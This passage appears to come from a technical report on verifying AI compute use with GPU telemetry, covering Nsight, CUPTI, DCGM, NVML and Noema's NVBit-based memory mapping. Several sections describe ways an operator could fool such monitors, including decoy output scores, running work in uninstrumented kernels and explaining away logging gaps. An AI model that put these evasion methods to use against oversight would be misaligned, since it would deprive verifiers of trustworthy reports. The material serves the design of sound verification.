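A verifier might use the same kind of prediction to look for undeclared work. If an operator says its GPUs only serve a certain model, and decode passes suddenly take longer than predicted for the declared workload, another job may be sharing the hardware. One of the faults in Du and colleagues' test suite is a program that runs heavy matrix multiplications on the same GPU. But the system learns what is normal from past data, and they warn that it may miss problems that were there from the start. It may also miss a secret job that was already running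 when the data was collected. The system also takes the size of the workload from the operator's software, so an operator could explain away a slow pass by reporting more users.

### Software on the host

All of these methods need software on the host. CUPTI must run inside the operator's program, Nsight Systems must run on the operator's machine, and LatencyPrism needs permission to attach to other programs. Blackwell's hardware timestamps also depend on host software, because CUPTI still has to collect them and pass them on.

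Nsight Systems can miss GPU work even when it is set to trace the whole system. It normally traces one program and whatever that program starts. According to NVIDIA, its system-wide option covers only programs that the same user launches after tracing begins, so it would miss kernels from a training job that was already running or belonged to another user. On Linux, unless the person tracing has full administrative rights, each program must also start with a setting that permits system-wide tracing. These restrictions are reasonable for engineers sharing a machine, but because of them a verifier couldn't treat an empty timeline as proof that the GPU was idle.

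By default, Nsight Systems uses CUPTI in a mode that allows only one tool at a time, so a program that already uses CUPTI to profile itself can prevent an outside trace. Newer drivers allow several tools at once if every tool supports it. In confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a workload so that even the operator can't read it, hardware timestamps are unavailable and Nsight Systems has to time kernels in software instead.

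### Other vendors' tools

Other vendors' tools vary a good deal in what they record. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that users could get each kernel's duration on AMD's MI300 and Google's TPU v5e, as on NVIDIA GPUs, but not on chips from Cerebras, SambaNova or Groq. (The paper is inconsistent about Intel's Gaudi.) On AMD GPUs, PyTorch traces link each launch on the CPU to its kernel, and AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* shows how to follow the links in either direction. *AI Flame Graphs* (Gregg, 2024), written while Gregg worked at Intel, describes a different approach for the company's Data Center GPU Max. The GPU sampled stalled instructions, those waiting for something, and eBPF identified the CPU code that had launched them. This located delays inside a kernel, whereas an ordinary trace gives only the kernel's start and end. In a profile of Llama 2 7B, two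 instructions accounted for 27% of the samples. The tool could profile a program without restarting it, but the first release had moderate overhead on some workloads, and getting a machine ready to profile PyTorch could take more than a week.

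## Reading counters inside the GPU with Nsight Compute and lighter monitors

A trace shows when each kernel started and ended, which is only enough to estimate how many bytes it read. GPUs have performance counters that measure this memory traffic directly. NVIDIA's tools for reading these counters range from Nsight Compute, which runs one kernel many times to produce a detailed report, to monitors that collect a few averages every second for months.

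### What Nsight Compute reports

Nsight Compute profiles single kernels. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, it starts the program and loads measuring libraries into it. Whenever the program launches a kernel, these libraries collect the readings the user requested, which NVIDIA calls metrics. The tool calculates many metrics from several raw counters.

A full report covers how close the arithmetic units and the memory came to their maximum speed, how often the caches held the needed data, which machine instructions the kernel ran, and what its threads were waiting for. For the largest matrix multiplication in the Llama example, during decode, it should show about 235 MB read from memory, memory running near its limit and arithmetic units mostly idle. The mix of instructions would also help to settle the number format, because the GPU multiplies one-byte and two-byte numbers with different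 instructions. (It isn't conclusive, since some software stores weights in one byte and converts them to two before multiplying.)

### Kernel replay

A GPU has few counter registers and can't combine every counter with every other. Even a single metric may depend on more counters than the chip can record at once, as NVIDIA notes in its guide to CUPTI. CPU profilers get around a similar shortage by rotating events through the counters and scaling up the results. Nsight Compute normally runs the kernel again for each group of counters, which NVIDIA calls kernel replay:

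1. It saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access.
2. It runs the kernel and reads the first group of counters.
3. It works out which parts of memory the kernel wrote and restores their old contents.
4. It runs the kernel again and reads the next group, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has every group.

If a model's weights were not restored between passes, a kernel that changes them would change them again on every pass, and the program would continue with the wrong weights.

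The cost can be worked out roughly for the matrix multiplication above, which normally takes 78 microseconds. Suppose the requested metrics need ten passes, and the weights and key-value cache fill 20 GB of an 80 GB GPU. The total time is then

T = t_save + 10 × t_run + 9 × t_restore.

Saving 20 GB within the GPU means reading and writing every byte, and that 40 GB of traffic takes 13.3 milliseconds at 3 terabytes a second. The ten runs take another 0.78 milliseconds. The nine restorations take almost no time because the kernel writes only 57 KB. The total is about 14 milliseconds, or 180 times the kernel's normal duration, and nearly all of it is spent saving memory that the kernel never changes. Profiling all 320 or so kernels in a decode pass this way would take over 4 seconds per token instead of 5.6 milliseconds, not counting the time Nsight Compute needs to find the changed memory and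 reset the cache.

The overhead could be much higher on a real server. Serving software often fills most of the GPU's memory with key-value cache, which leaves no room for a copy, so Nsight Compute has to use the host's memory. Copying 70 GB to the host at 50 GB a second takes 1.4 seconds, about 18,000 times as long as the kernel. Restoring memory also takes longer when a kernel writes a lot. If one kernel updated all 16 GB of the model's weights during training, the nine restorations would add almost 100 milliseconds. Nsight Compute doesn't save or restore anything when the requested metrics fit into a single pass.

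### What replay changes

Kernel replay also changes the conditions under which a kernel runs. Nsight Compute normally resets the cache before each pass so that every pass starts from the same state. In ordinary use, a kernel may find data that the previous kernel left in the cache. The replayed kernel has to fetch that data from main memory, so its measured memory traffic can be higher than in ordinary use.

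A kernel that waits partway through for a response from the CPU usually hangs when the profiler runs it a second time, because the CPU responds only during the first pass. Kernels that depend on one another can also hang if the profiler runs them one at a time. This is a serious obstacle to profiling large models, which operators spread over many GPUs, because the kernels that exchange data between GPUs have to wait for each other.

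NVIDIA offers two main alternatives. In *application replay*, the whole program runs once for each pass, so Nsight Compute doesn't have to save and restore memory between passes. But the program has to launch the same kernels in every run, because Nsight Compute matches them by name, launch dimensions and order. A chatbot server won't do this unless someone feeds it recorded requests and controls how it groups them. In *range replay*, Nsight Compute records a stretch of CUDA calls and repeats the whole stretch, so the kernels in it can overlap. Much serving software uses CUDA graphs, but range replay doesn't support the calls that manage them. Nsight Compute can instead profile a graph as a single item, but then it doesn't give separate figures for the graph's kernels.

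A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Get the total L2 Cache data volume during the complete execution* confirms that Nsight Compute doesn't directly support profiling a whole application. Nsight Compute would be most useful to a verifier on a test machine, where the operator could run a copy of the declared model while other machines handle users' requests. Coarser readings from the live servers could then be compared with the detailed readings from the test machine.

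### Range profiling

CUPTI gives programmers four other ways to read what happens inside a GPU.

*Range profiling* gives counter totals for a stretch of GPU work, which can be anything from one kernel to thousands. The user lists the metrics and marks where each range begins and ends, and CUPTI returns one set of totals per range. If the GPU can count all the metrics in one pass, the work runs only once and the slowdown can be small. Otherwise the work has to run again. CUPTI can replay single kernels itself, but for longer ranges the user must either save and restore the GPU's memory or rerun the program.

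The user can also let CUPTI treat every kernel as a separate range. CUPTI then waits for each kernel to finish before starting the next, which can slow a program considerably if its kernels normally overlap. Ranges that the user marks avoid this.

Profiling a range around one decode pass could measure the bytes read per token, for which the memory bandwidth calculation in the first section gave only an upper limit. But whoever sets the range has to know where a pass begins, which is easy for the developers of the serving software and harder for anyone else.

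### PM Sampling

*PM Sampling*, which NVIDIA added in CUDA 12.6, reads the GPU's performance monitors at regular intervals. The user supplies a list of metrics and an interval, and CUPTI returns a series of timestamped readings. The metrics include how busy the tensor cores (the GPU's units for multiplying matrices) were, how much data moved to and from memory, and how much went to the host or to other GPUs.

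CUPTI rejects any list of counters that would need more than one pass, so nothing has to run twice and the slowdown should be low. The readings cover the GPU as a whole and don't include kernel names. To match them to kernels, an inspector would have to line them up with a trace.

According to NVIDIA, Nsight Systems can take similar readings, by default 10,000 times a second. At that rate, the 26-millisecond prefill in the Llama example would get about 260 readings and each decode pass 56, but a single layer in decode would get only one or two. A plot would show the change from prefill to decode clearly, but most kernels would be too short to see.

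How fast CUPTI can sample depends on the GPU. Larger and busier chips produce more data, and if the program collecting the readings falls behind, the buffer overflows and some readings are lost. On the A100's chip and the older Turing generation, CUPTI has to space its samples by clock cycles rather than at fixed time intervals, according to NVIDIA's *pm sampling* reference. The number of readings per second therefore changes with the clock speed.

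### PC Sampling

*PC Sampling* is closer to what PEBS does on a CPU. It samples the program counter (PC), which holds the address of the instruction that a thread has reached. At a fixed interval, each of the GPU's multiprocessors picks a random active group of 32 threads and records its current instruction and, if the group is waiting, the reason. The user can set the interval from 32 clock cycles to about 2 billion.

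An H100 has 132 multiprocessors. If they run at 1.7 GHz and each sample every 4,096 cycles, they produce about 55 million samples a second. CUPTI therefore reports how many samples fell on each instruction and for what reasons, but not when. A user can see that an instruction spent most of its time waiting for memory, but not whether this happened early or late in the run.

In its continuous mode, PC Sampling lets kernels overlap as usual and adds very little overhead. Unlike a PEBS record, a PC sample contains no data addresses or register contents, so it can't help locate a model's weights. CUPTI also can't sample two CUDA contexts (roughly, two programs' shares of the GPU) on the same GPU at once. A verifier who sampled the declared program would therefore miss a second program running beside it.

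### SASS metrics

SASS is the machine code of NVIDIA's GPUs, and the *SASS Metric API* gives exact counts for each instruction. The user picks the metrics, and CUPTI patches the kernel's code to count events as it runs. The result might show that one load instruction ran 4 million times and another never ran. CUPTI can give the counts for the whole GPU or for each multiprocessor.

This is the slowest of the four methods because extra code runs for every patched instruction. NVIDIA doesn't give a single figure for the slowdown, since it depends on how many instructions CUPTI patches. CUPTI can reduce the slowdown by patching only the kernels that the program launches while measurement is on. The patched code would also distort the hardware counters, so CUPTI collects SASS metrics in a separate pass. The SASS counts remain correct even when the kernel runs slowly.

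### Monitors that run continuously

Data center operators need to know which GPUs are busy, idle or broken without stopping customers' work. NVIDIA offers two main tools for this. NVML (NVIDIA Management Library) is the library behind nvidia-smi, the command most people use to check on a GPU. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) is a separate program for monitoring many GPUs at once.

"GPU utilization" is the best-known reading but one of the least informative. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which documents the Harvard institute's monitoring dashboard, defines it as the percentage of time during which a kernel was running. An H100 continuously running a kernel on only one of its 132 multiprocessors would therefore show 100% utilization.

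DCGM's profiling metrics are better because they come from hardware counters. For the same kernel, DCGM would show multiprocessor activity below 1%. It can also report how busy the tensor cores and memory were, and how much data crossed the links to the host and other GPUs. On newer GPUs it can separate tensor-core activity by number format. DCGM gives one reading a second by default and at most one every 100 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling* page for DCGM. NVIDIA describes the overhead as low. Reading these counters requires administrator rights.

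Every DCGM reading is an average over its interval. In one second, the Llama example runs almost 180 decode passes and about 57,000 kernels, which DCGM reduces to one number per metric. Different activities can therefore give the same reading. Tensor activity of 20% might mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors worked at full speed for the whole second, that all of them worked at a fifth of full speed, or that all of them worked at full speed for a fifth of a second and then stopped.

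Together, the averages still give some indication of the workload. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, DCGM showed an A100's tensor cores at 93% with no measurable memory traffic while a test program multiplied matrices. Decode for a single user would show nearly the opposite pattern, with memory activity near its practical maximum of about 80% and the tensor cores mostly idle. The Harvard dashboard uses thresholds on such readings to sort GPUs into 12 categories, listed in Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*. But its "tensor-heavy compute" category covers both training and large-scale inference, which a verifier would often most want to tell apart.

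DCGM also competes with Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute for the same counters, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's profiling metrics before using either tool. During a pause, DCGM returns blank values for these metrics, and one user's pause applies to every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors. If a verifier relied on DCGM logs, an operator could readily explain a gap by saying that an engineer was debugging something, and this would often be true.

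### How accurate are the averages?

NVML has had better counters of its own since the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues tested them at RWTH Aachen University for *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026). The counters run all the time, and NVML calculates an average from the difference between two readings at least 100 milliseconds apart. A short burst of work between the readings still counts toward the average. Wassermann and colleagues saw no conflict with DCGM or the Nsight tools.

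They took readings every minute for four weeks from 208 H100s in normal use and compared them with the GPUs' power consumption. Power had a correlation of 0.79 with the old utilization figure and 0.95 with the new counter for multiprocessor utilization. So even at one reading a minute, the better counters track quite closely how hard a chip is working.

For several scientific programs, Wassermann and colleagues found that NVML's multiprocessor utilization differed from Nsight Compute's by an average of 28 percentage points. One reason is that NVML's average includes the time between kernels, while Nsight Compute measures only the kernels. Another is that NVML counts clock cycles, and the clock slows down when the GPU is idle. For example, a GPU that is fully busy for half a second at 1,980 MHz and then idle for half a second at 345 MHz is busy for 85% of the cycles. Correcting for both effects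 reduced the average difference to 2.3 points. A verifier could make the same correction, but would also need clock speed readings.

### The tools compared

| Tool | Granularity | Overhead | Fitness for a deployed system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nsight Compute | One kernel, with hundreds of possible metrics | Very high with replay: about 180-fold in the example, and far more if GPU memory is full | Poor; better on a test copy |
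| Range profiling | One kernel or a marked stretch of work | Low for a single pass; otherwise the work has to run again | Fair, if the metrics fit in one pass and someone can mark the ranges |
| PM Sampling | Whole GPU, many readings per millisecond at the fastest rates | Low; never repeats work | Good for detailed checks |
| PC Sampling | One instruction, without times | Very low in continuous mode | Fair; covers one program at a time |
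| SASS metrics | One instruction, with exact counts | High; runs patched code | Poor |
| NVML | Whole GPU, 100 milliseconds or longer for the newer counters | Low | Good, but coarse |
| DCGM | Whole GPU, usually one second | Low | Good, but coarse; has to pause for other profilers |

A verifier would probably have to combine these tools. NVML or DCGM could run all the time, and the verifier could use PM Sampling for a closer look at random moments or when the averages seemed odd.

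### Counters that only the vendor's software can read

*KPerfIR* (Guan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU profiler that doesn't rely on the chip makers' tools. It is built into Triton, an open-source compiler for GPU kernels. As Triton compiles a kernel, the profiler inserts instructions that read the GPU's clock at the start and end of chosen regions, which gives a timeline of the kernel's execution. Each reading takes about 33 clock cycles. In tests on matrix multiplication and attention, profiling slowed the kernels by around 8% on average and by no more than 15% in the most complicated case. The timeline showed that a badly placed wait in an attention kernel was delaying data loading, and the improved kernel was 24% faster.

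But the inserted instructions can read only what the chip's instruction set exposes. Guan and colleagues point out that Nsight Compute and AMD's profilers also use undocumented performance registers, which other developers can reach only through the vendors' libraries.

A verifier would have trouble checking such readings independently. Because the registers are undocumented, it couldn't write its own program to read them and compare the results with NVIDIA's. It would also have to trust NVIDIA's account of what each metric measures and the formulas that turn raw counts into metrics. Even NVML's newer counters return only calculated averages, and Wassermann and colleagues could not access the raw values.

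The vendor also decides which readings remain available. In CUDA 13.0, NVIDIA removed two of CUPTI's older interfaces for reading counters, so tools built on them had to switch to newer interfaces. NVIDIA says CUPTI supports only a reduced set of metrics on some GPU models, including the RTX 5090D. An inspection scheme that depended on a particular counter could stop working after a software update or on a new chip.

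### Accelerators without fine sampling

Other accelerators may lack the necessary hardware. In *Fake Runs, Real Fixes*, Zarkadas, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) describe work at Google to speed up language models on an in-house accelerator that had no hardware for sampling the program counter. They note that many tools depend on this kind of hardware support. Ordinary performance counters did not give them enough detail, because the counters gave averages for whole operations and the chip could record only a few at a time.

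They also decided against inserting measuring code, because it would have meant recompiling models whose code changed constantly. Inserted code also changes how a program uses the hardware, so counter readings taken at the same time no longer describe the original program.

Instead, Zarkadas and colleagues recorded a piece of the model's execution and replayed it in a simulator left over from the accelerator's design. To make the recording, a debugger stopped the accelerator at a chosen instruction and then ran the program one instruction at a time. Before each instruction, it saved the contents of any registers and memory the instruction was about to read, unless an earlier instruction in the recording had produced them. The simulator showed, instruction by instruction, which units were busy and which were waiting. Using this information, they made a common operation for exchanging data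 between chips up to 15% faster and cut the time to generate a token by up to 4.1%.

An outside party would find this hard to reproduce. Debuggers are common, but an accurate simulator of a chip usually belongs to the company that designed the chip. Single-stepping also nearly stops the model during recording. The recording contains values from memory, which could include weights and users' text. A verifier could learn more from those values than from any counter, but an operator would have good reason to withhold them.

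## Mapping a model's memory by instrumenting GPU code

A performance counter can show that a kernel read 235 MB from memory, but not which addresses it read. To find out where a GPU keeps a model's weights, a verifier needs the addresses of reads and writes, and a way to infer from them what each region of memory holds. By 2025 Noema Research, an organization that develops monitoring tools for agreements on AI, had shown on a GPU that this is possible, at least when nobody is trying to prevent it.

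Noema wants to place monitors, which it calls virtual embassies, inside operators' servers to answer outsiders' questions, such as how much autonomous hacking a company has sold to customers in a certain country. A monitor would first have to find the important objects in the GPU's memory, including the weights, the key-value cache and the output scores, which are the numbers a model gives to every possible next token so that the serving software can pick one. The search could not rely on knowledge of the model's architecture or the software that runs it. *Sealed computation towards low friction proof of locality*, a later Noema proposal that builds on the memory work, makes it a requirement that operators not have to publish their inference software.

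### Telling objects apart by how the GPU uses them

A GPU uses these objects in quite different ways, as the steps of inference imply:

| Object | Writes | Reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Once, at startup | Every pass |
| One expert in a mixture-of-experts model | Once, at startup | Only passes in which the model chooses that expert |
| Key-value cache | New entries on every pass | All of a user's earlier entries, on every pass |
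| Activations | Many times per pass, over old values | Soon after each write |
| Output scores | Once per pass, at the end | Right afterwards, to choose the token |

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes how to copy a neural network's design by monitoring a small device's memory traffic. During inference, the device writes activations and then reads them back as input to the next layer, but it only reads the weights and the input image. The attack uses this difference to reconstruct how the layers are connected.

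The pattern is just as regular on a large server, where serving software only reads the weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), PyTorch and the popular serving program vLLM also put the weights in large contiguous regions. To prevent theft, *CloakLM* proposes obfuscating this layout so that a thief can't easily find them. An operator could therefore have an honest security reason for making its memory harder for a verifier to map.

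### From the CPU to the GPU

Noema started with models running on a CPU. It recorded the memory events of an inference program, then used the recording to calculate features, such as the number of writes, for each page of memory (a small fixed-size block, here 4 KB). Using these features, it could reconstruct the memory layout of models with a broad range of architectures and sizes, under different batch sizes, inputs and ways of choosing the next token.

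The paper calls its raw data "performance events" but doesn't specify what mechanism supplied them. On an Intel CPU, PEBS could provide the right kind of addresses. But the paper also describes collecting *all* the program's memory events, whereas PEBS records only a sample, so it would be a mistake to treat this work as a demonstration of PEBS.

Recording everything first is impractical on a GPU, where hundreds of thousands of threads may be using memory at the same time. In the Llama example from earlier sections, the GPU reads 16 GB of weights for every token. If each group of 32 threads reads 128 bytes at a time, that is 125 million reads per token. At 8 bytes per address, the addresses alone take up 1 GB per token, or about 180 GB a second at full speed, while the link to the host in the earlier example carries 50 GB a second.

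The researchers concluded that the GPU itself had to boil the addresses down to a summary as they arose, and then forget them. (Memory allocations are an exception. The CPU requests these, and there are few enough that the monitor can record every one.)

CUPTI can keep a total on the GPU of how many times a multiprocessor has loaded data from main memory, but it can't break that total down by page. Even the SASS metrics, for which CUPTI patches a kernel's code, count only events on NVIDIA's list, so the researchers had to insert their own code.

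### How NVBit exposes addresses

They used NVBit, NVIDIA's binary-instrumentation tool for GPU code. It works on compiled kernels, so it doesn't need the source code:

1. The program asks the CUDA driver to launch a kernel. NVBit intercepts the request and gets hold of the kernel's machine code.
2. The monitor goes through the instructions and picks out those that read or write memory. Before each one, NVBit inserts a call to a small function supplied by the monitor.
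3. The GPU runs the modified kernel. Whenever a thread reaches one of these calls, the function receives the details of the memory instruction, including the address, and updates the summary.
4. The original instruction then runs as usual.

The instrumented kernel should compute the same result as before, only more slowly. An operator might still hesitate to allow instrumentation, because a tool that can insert measuring code into every kernel could also insert code that alters the model's output or copies its weights. Noema notes that modifying kernels before launch might help regulators restrict certain kinds of computation.

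NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer can also report memory accesses. *PASTA* (Lin, Jeon and Zhou, 2026) compares it with NVBit. Compute Sanitizer can inspect only some instructions, such as those that use memory or make threads wait for each other. NVBit covers all instructions, but takes much more work to program and may slow the GPU down more.

*PASTA* is a framework for building analysis tools on top of either one. Its main advantage is speed. Conventional tools write each event to a buffer on the GPU, and when the buffer is full, the GPU's threads stop and wait for the CPU to empty it. With *PASTA*, groups of GPU threads analyze the events on the GPU, and the CPU gets only the results. Lin and colleagues report that this made analysis up to 13,000 times faster than with conventional tools, though an instrumented model may still run much more slowly than normal.

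*PASTA* also identifies individual arrays, which the driver's allocation records don't show. PyTorch requests a large block of GPU memory from the driver and divides it up by its own rules, so a monitor that watches the driver records one big allocation where PyTorch has placed hundreds of arrays. *PASTA* gets the missing information from callbacks, which PyTorch uses to report each array as it creates or deletes it. A developer can rely on these reports, but a verifier who doesn't trust the operator's software would have to infer the arrays' boundaries from the memory traffic, as Noema did.

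### Fitting the summary into memory

The obvious summary is a table with a row for each page and a column for each feature, such as the number of reads, the number of writes, or the number of accesses with a certain data type. An 80 GB GPU has about 20 million pages of 4 KB. With 60 features of 8 bytes each, the table would take

20 million × 60 × 8 bytes ≈ 10 GB,

an eighth of the GPU's memory. A monitor this big would leave less room for the key-value cache and change how the server runs.

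Noema instead used *count-min sketches*, which store approximate counts in much less space. A sketch is a grid of counters with d rows and w columns. Each row has its own hash function, a fixed rule that maps each page number to a seemingly random position in that row. When a thread reads a page, the monitor applies all d hash functions to the page number and adds 1 to the counter at each resulting position. To look up a page's count, it takes the smallest value among the same d counters.

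The sketch has far fewer counters than there are pages, so pages have to share them. Suppose a program reads page A 900 times, page B 40 times and page C 7 times. In the top row, C shares a counter with A, so that counter holds 907. In the middle row, C shares with B, and the counter holds 47. In the bottom row, C has a counter to itself, which holds 7. The minimum is 7, the correct count. Sharing can only raise a counter, so the smallest one is always closest to the true count, and a sketch never underestimates.

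The size of the grid determines how far it may overestimate. Let N be the total number of accesses to all pages. If

w = e/ε and d = ln(1/δ),

both rounded up, where e ≈ 2.718, then the estimate for a page is too high by more than εN with a probability of at most δ. The proof is short. The accesses to other pages spread over w counters, so on average they add at most N/w = εN/e to the page's counter in any one row. A quantity that can't be negative exceeds e times its average with a probability of at most 1/e. The estimate is off by more than εN only if this happens in all d rows, and the probability of that is at most (1/e)^d, which is no more than δ.

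With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the sketch needs 27,183 counters in each of 5 rows, which take up 1.1 MB. Sixty sketches, one per feature, take 65 MB instead of 10 GB. Noema's researchers report an even larger reduction, of several orders of magnitude.

This saving reduces accuracy, because the error in a page's estimate depends on the traffic to the whole memory rather than to that page. The error is large for language models, which read all their weights about equally often. The Llama model's 16 GB of weights fill 3.9 million pages, and each counter in the sketch above would hold the combined traffic of about 144 of them. After 100 decode passes, the true count for a weight page would be 3,200 reads, but the estimate would be about 460,000, and an unused page would get about the same estimate.

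The sketch works very well with a small model. A model with 50 million two-byte weights fills 24,000 pages, and more than 90% of those would have at least one counter that no other page uses. To do equally well with the Llama model, the sketches would need about 10 GB, which is no better than the exact table. The results could therefore depend a lot on the size of the test models, which Noema's researchers don't state.

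There may be ways around this. Weights occupy long runs of neighboring pages whose errors are nearly independent, so a program could remove much of the noise by averaging over a whole run. The first weight matrix in each Llama layer, for example, covers 12,288 pages. Another option would be to track 2 MB regions instead of small pages. An exact table for the whole GPU would then take only about 19 MB. It would still show where the weights are, but it would blur smaller objects. Llama 3.1 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so a set of output scores at four bytes each takes about half a megabyte and would be hard to tell apart from other data in the same region.

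### The experiment

To turn the summaries into a map, Noema treats the problem as one of image recognition. A program that finds objects in a photograph labels each pixel as road, car, sky and so on. Noema treats GPU memory as an image one pixel high, in which each page is a pixel. Instead of three color values, each page has its set of features, including the direction of accesses (read or write), the cache settings and the data type.

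The researchers used a script to generate the training data by launching about 1,000 inference processes with different architectures, model sizes, batch sizes, maximum lengths and ways of choosing tokens. Because they had set up each process, they knew what every page held. They then trained a small one-dimensional convolutional neural network, which slides the same filters along its input, to predict each page's contents from the features.

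On runs held out of training, the network labeled 95% of pages correctly. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, which implies about 14 kinds of object, and always guessing the most common kind would be right about 33% of the time. The results relied on only two minutes of inference. As far as the researchers know, nobody had previously tracked memory activity page by page across a modern GPU.

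This is good evidence that access patterns alone contain most of what a verifier would need to map the model's memory, since the network performed well even though the sketches made the features quite noisy. But accuracy averaged over pages can hide errors on small objects. The output scores in the Llama example fill about 125 pages out of millions, so a network could mislabel all of them and still reach 95% accuracy. A verifier who wants to read those scores needs to know the network's accuracy on those pages, which the overall figure doesn't show.

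The test runs also came from the same script as the training runs. They show that the network can handle new combinations of the script's settings, but a company's private serving software might arrange memory in ways the script never does. The researchers list training on more configurations as future work.

They had also not yet tried to make the monitor fast, and they give no figure for the slowdown. They suggest reducing it by launching the instrumented version of a kernel only some of the time, or by updating the sketches only during certain slices of the GPU's clock. Either should work well for weights, which the GPU reads in the same way on every pass.

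Their most radical suggestion is to drop the neural network. The machine code of a matrix multiplication already shows that it reads two arrays and writes a third. A program that could analyze this code might identify the arrays directly, without counting anything. The researchers admit that they may have used machine learning on what is really a computer science problem. *Sealed computation* mentions work in progress on locating activations without extra GPU computation, but doesn't explain how.

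### The semantic gap

Security researchers ran into a similar problem in the early 2000s. A hypervisor can read all the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so it is a good place to look for malware from. But it has access only to bytes and registers, while researchers need to know about files and programs. This mismatch is called the semantic gap. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, illustrates it with the simple task of listing the programs running on a virtual machine. The hypervisor has to find the records that the operating system keeps about each program and work out which bytes are the program's name, its owner and so on. In Linux, such a record has more than 50 fields. One running copy of Linux had 29,488 core data structures of 231 types.

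The early tools relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. A new version of Linux comes out every two or three months, and each one can change the layout, so the experts couldn't keep up. Researchers moved on to automatic methods. In one, a tool observes a trusted copy of an operating system, learns what its data structures look like, and then searches for them in a copy that may have been compromised. Noema uses much the same method on inference processes.

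The precedent is encouraging about the engineering but much less so about security. Jain and colleagues found that every existing solution was built on the assumption that the operating system under inspection was benign, even though people usually inspected it because they feared it wasn't. Malware can exploit this assumption by, for instance, keeping its own record off the list of programs or running inside a harmless program that is on the list. A tool that reads the list will then miss the malware, even though its output looks orderly.

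Noema's 1,000 processes included no attempts to deceive the monitor, and the researchers leave robustness against interference from the host to future work. An operator's software could keep a decoy set of output scores for some harmless text and write and read them on every pass, just like the real ones. At half a megabyte per pass, this would barely slow the model, and a monitor that read the decoy would report the harmless text. A decoy set of weights, by contrast, would roughly halve decode speed, because the software would have to read another 16 GB on every pass.

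Some tools in the survey offer a partial answer. Their developers altered the fields of a data structure one by one to see which changes crashed the operating system. Malware can't safely change the fields that caused crashes, so the tools search only for those. Something similar might work for AI models. A GPU can't compute a layer without reading its weights, so an operator can add false reads but can't leave out the real ones. A monitor that looked for the minimum reads and writes a model needs would be harder to fool than a network trained on honest examples. It would probably also raise more false alarms, since a rule broad enough to match every disguised model will also match some innocent data.

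This works only if the monitor covers every kernel, which conflicts with the proposals for making it faster. Jain and colleagues note that tools which search memory only periodically can miss malware that appears and disappears between searches. If a monitor instruments one kernel in a hundred and the operator can predict which one, the operator can run anything in the other 99. Choosing kernels at random would be safer, but the monitor could still miss a brief job.

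NVBit also runs inside the operator's program, so the operator could start another program without it. *Sealed computation* assumes that special hardware would stop the operator from tampering with the monitor and that outsiders could inspect the monitor's source code.

### From locating to interpreting

Even if the map is correct and nobody has interfered, the verifier knows only where the weights and activations are, not what they mean. Noema calls the search for objects in memory *structural interpretability*, and leaves it to *functional interpretability* to assess which capabilities the objects represent.

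Reading the activations requires knowing both where the numbers are stored and how they are arranged, and the arrangement changes with the phase of work. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, explains that prefill produces a row of numbers for every token in the prompt, while decode produces one row for each user in the batch. In the Llama example, a row has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so a 1,000-token prompt produces an 8 MB array, but a decode pass for a single user produces only 8 KB. That is two pages of memory, so the activations most worth reading during decode are among the smallest objects on the monitor's map.

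Activations are also soon overwritten, because serving software reuses the same memory for one layer after another, and each layer in the example takes about 164 microseconds. A map built up over two minutes could show that two particular pages hold activations. To read the activations of layer 20, though, the monitor would have to copy those pages after that layer has written to them and before the next one does. NVBit could in principle do this, because it can insert code at any point in a kernel, but the monitor would have to identify which kernel belongs to layer 20.

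At that point the verifier has a list of 4,096 numbers, which a person can't interpret just by reading them. A report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, presents a tool that translates such lists into ordinary language. In a test, AI agents with the tool did better than agents using other methods at investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a related approach, in which researchers train a language model, the oracle, to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. When they tested it on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo, the oracle could uncover the word.

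These tools would bring a monitor much closer to answering Noema's question about hacking, but they would also make it less independent of the operator. Trained versions of the translation tool are available for a number of popular open models, which suggests that each model needs its own. To train one for a company's private model, a verifier would presumably need to run that model many times and collect its activations. So the search for objects may work without any knowledge of the architecture, but interpretation probably requires the operator's help or a copy of the model.

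The tool's translations may also be too coarse, even for someone with full access to the model. One way to check a translation is to rebuild the original activations from it. In tests on competition math problems, the rebuilt activations were not accurate enough to suggest that the translations reliably capture small differences, and those differences may include important details of a model's reasoning.

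## Telling training from inference by telemetry

A verifier can learn whether a GPU is changing a model's weights without finding the weights in memory or interpreting them. A GPU does different work in training than in inference, and some of the difference shows up in telemetry, the readings that data centers regularly collect from running hardware.

### What training adds

A forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. (For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the weights that the token uses.) The backward pass takes about 4N because the GPU does two calculations for each weight matrix, each with about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication. It calculates how the weights should change and how the error depends on the matrix's input, and it uses the second result to continue the backward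 pass through the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, three times as many as running the model on the same text.

For the 8-billion-weight Llama model from earlier sections, that is 16 billion operations per token for inference and 48 billion for training. Suppose eight GPUs train it together on batches of 131,072 tokens, or 16,384 tokens each, and each GPU does 600 trillion operations a second. A rough estimate of one iteration is:

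| Phase | Work per GPU | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | 262 trillion operations | 0.44 s |
| Backward pass | 524 trillion operations | 0.87 s |
| Exchange of gradients and new weights | 28 GB sent at 450 GB/s | 0.06 s, partly during the backward pass |
| Optimizer update | 28 GB read or written at 3 TB/s | 0.01 s |

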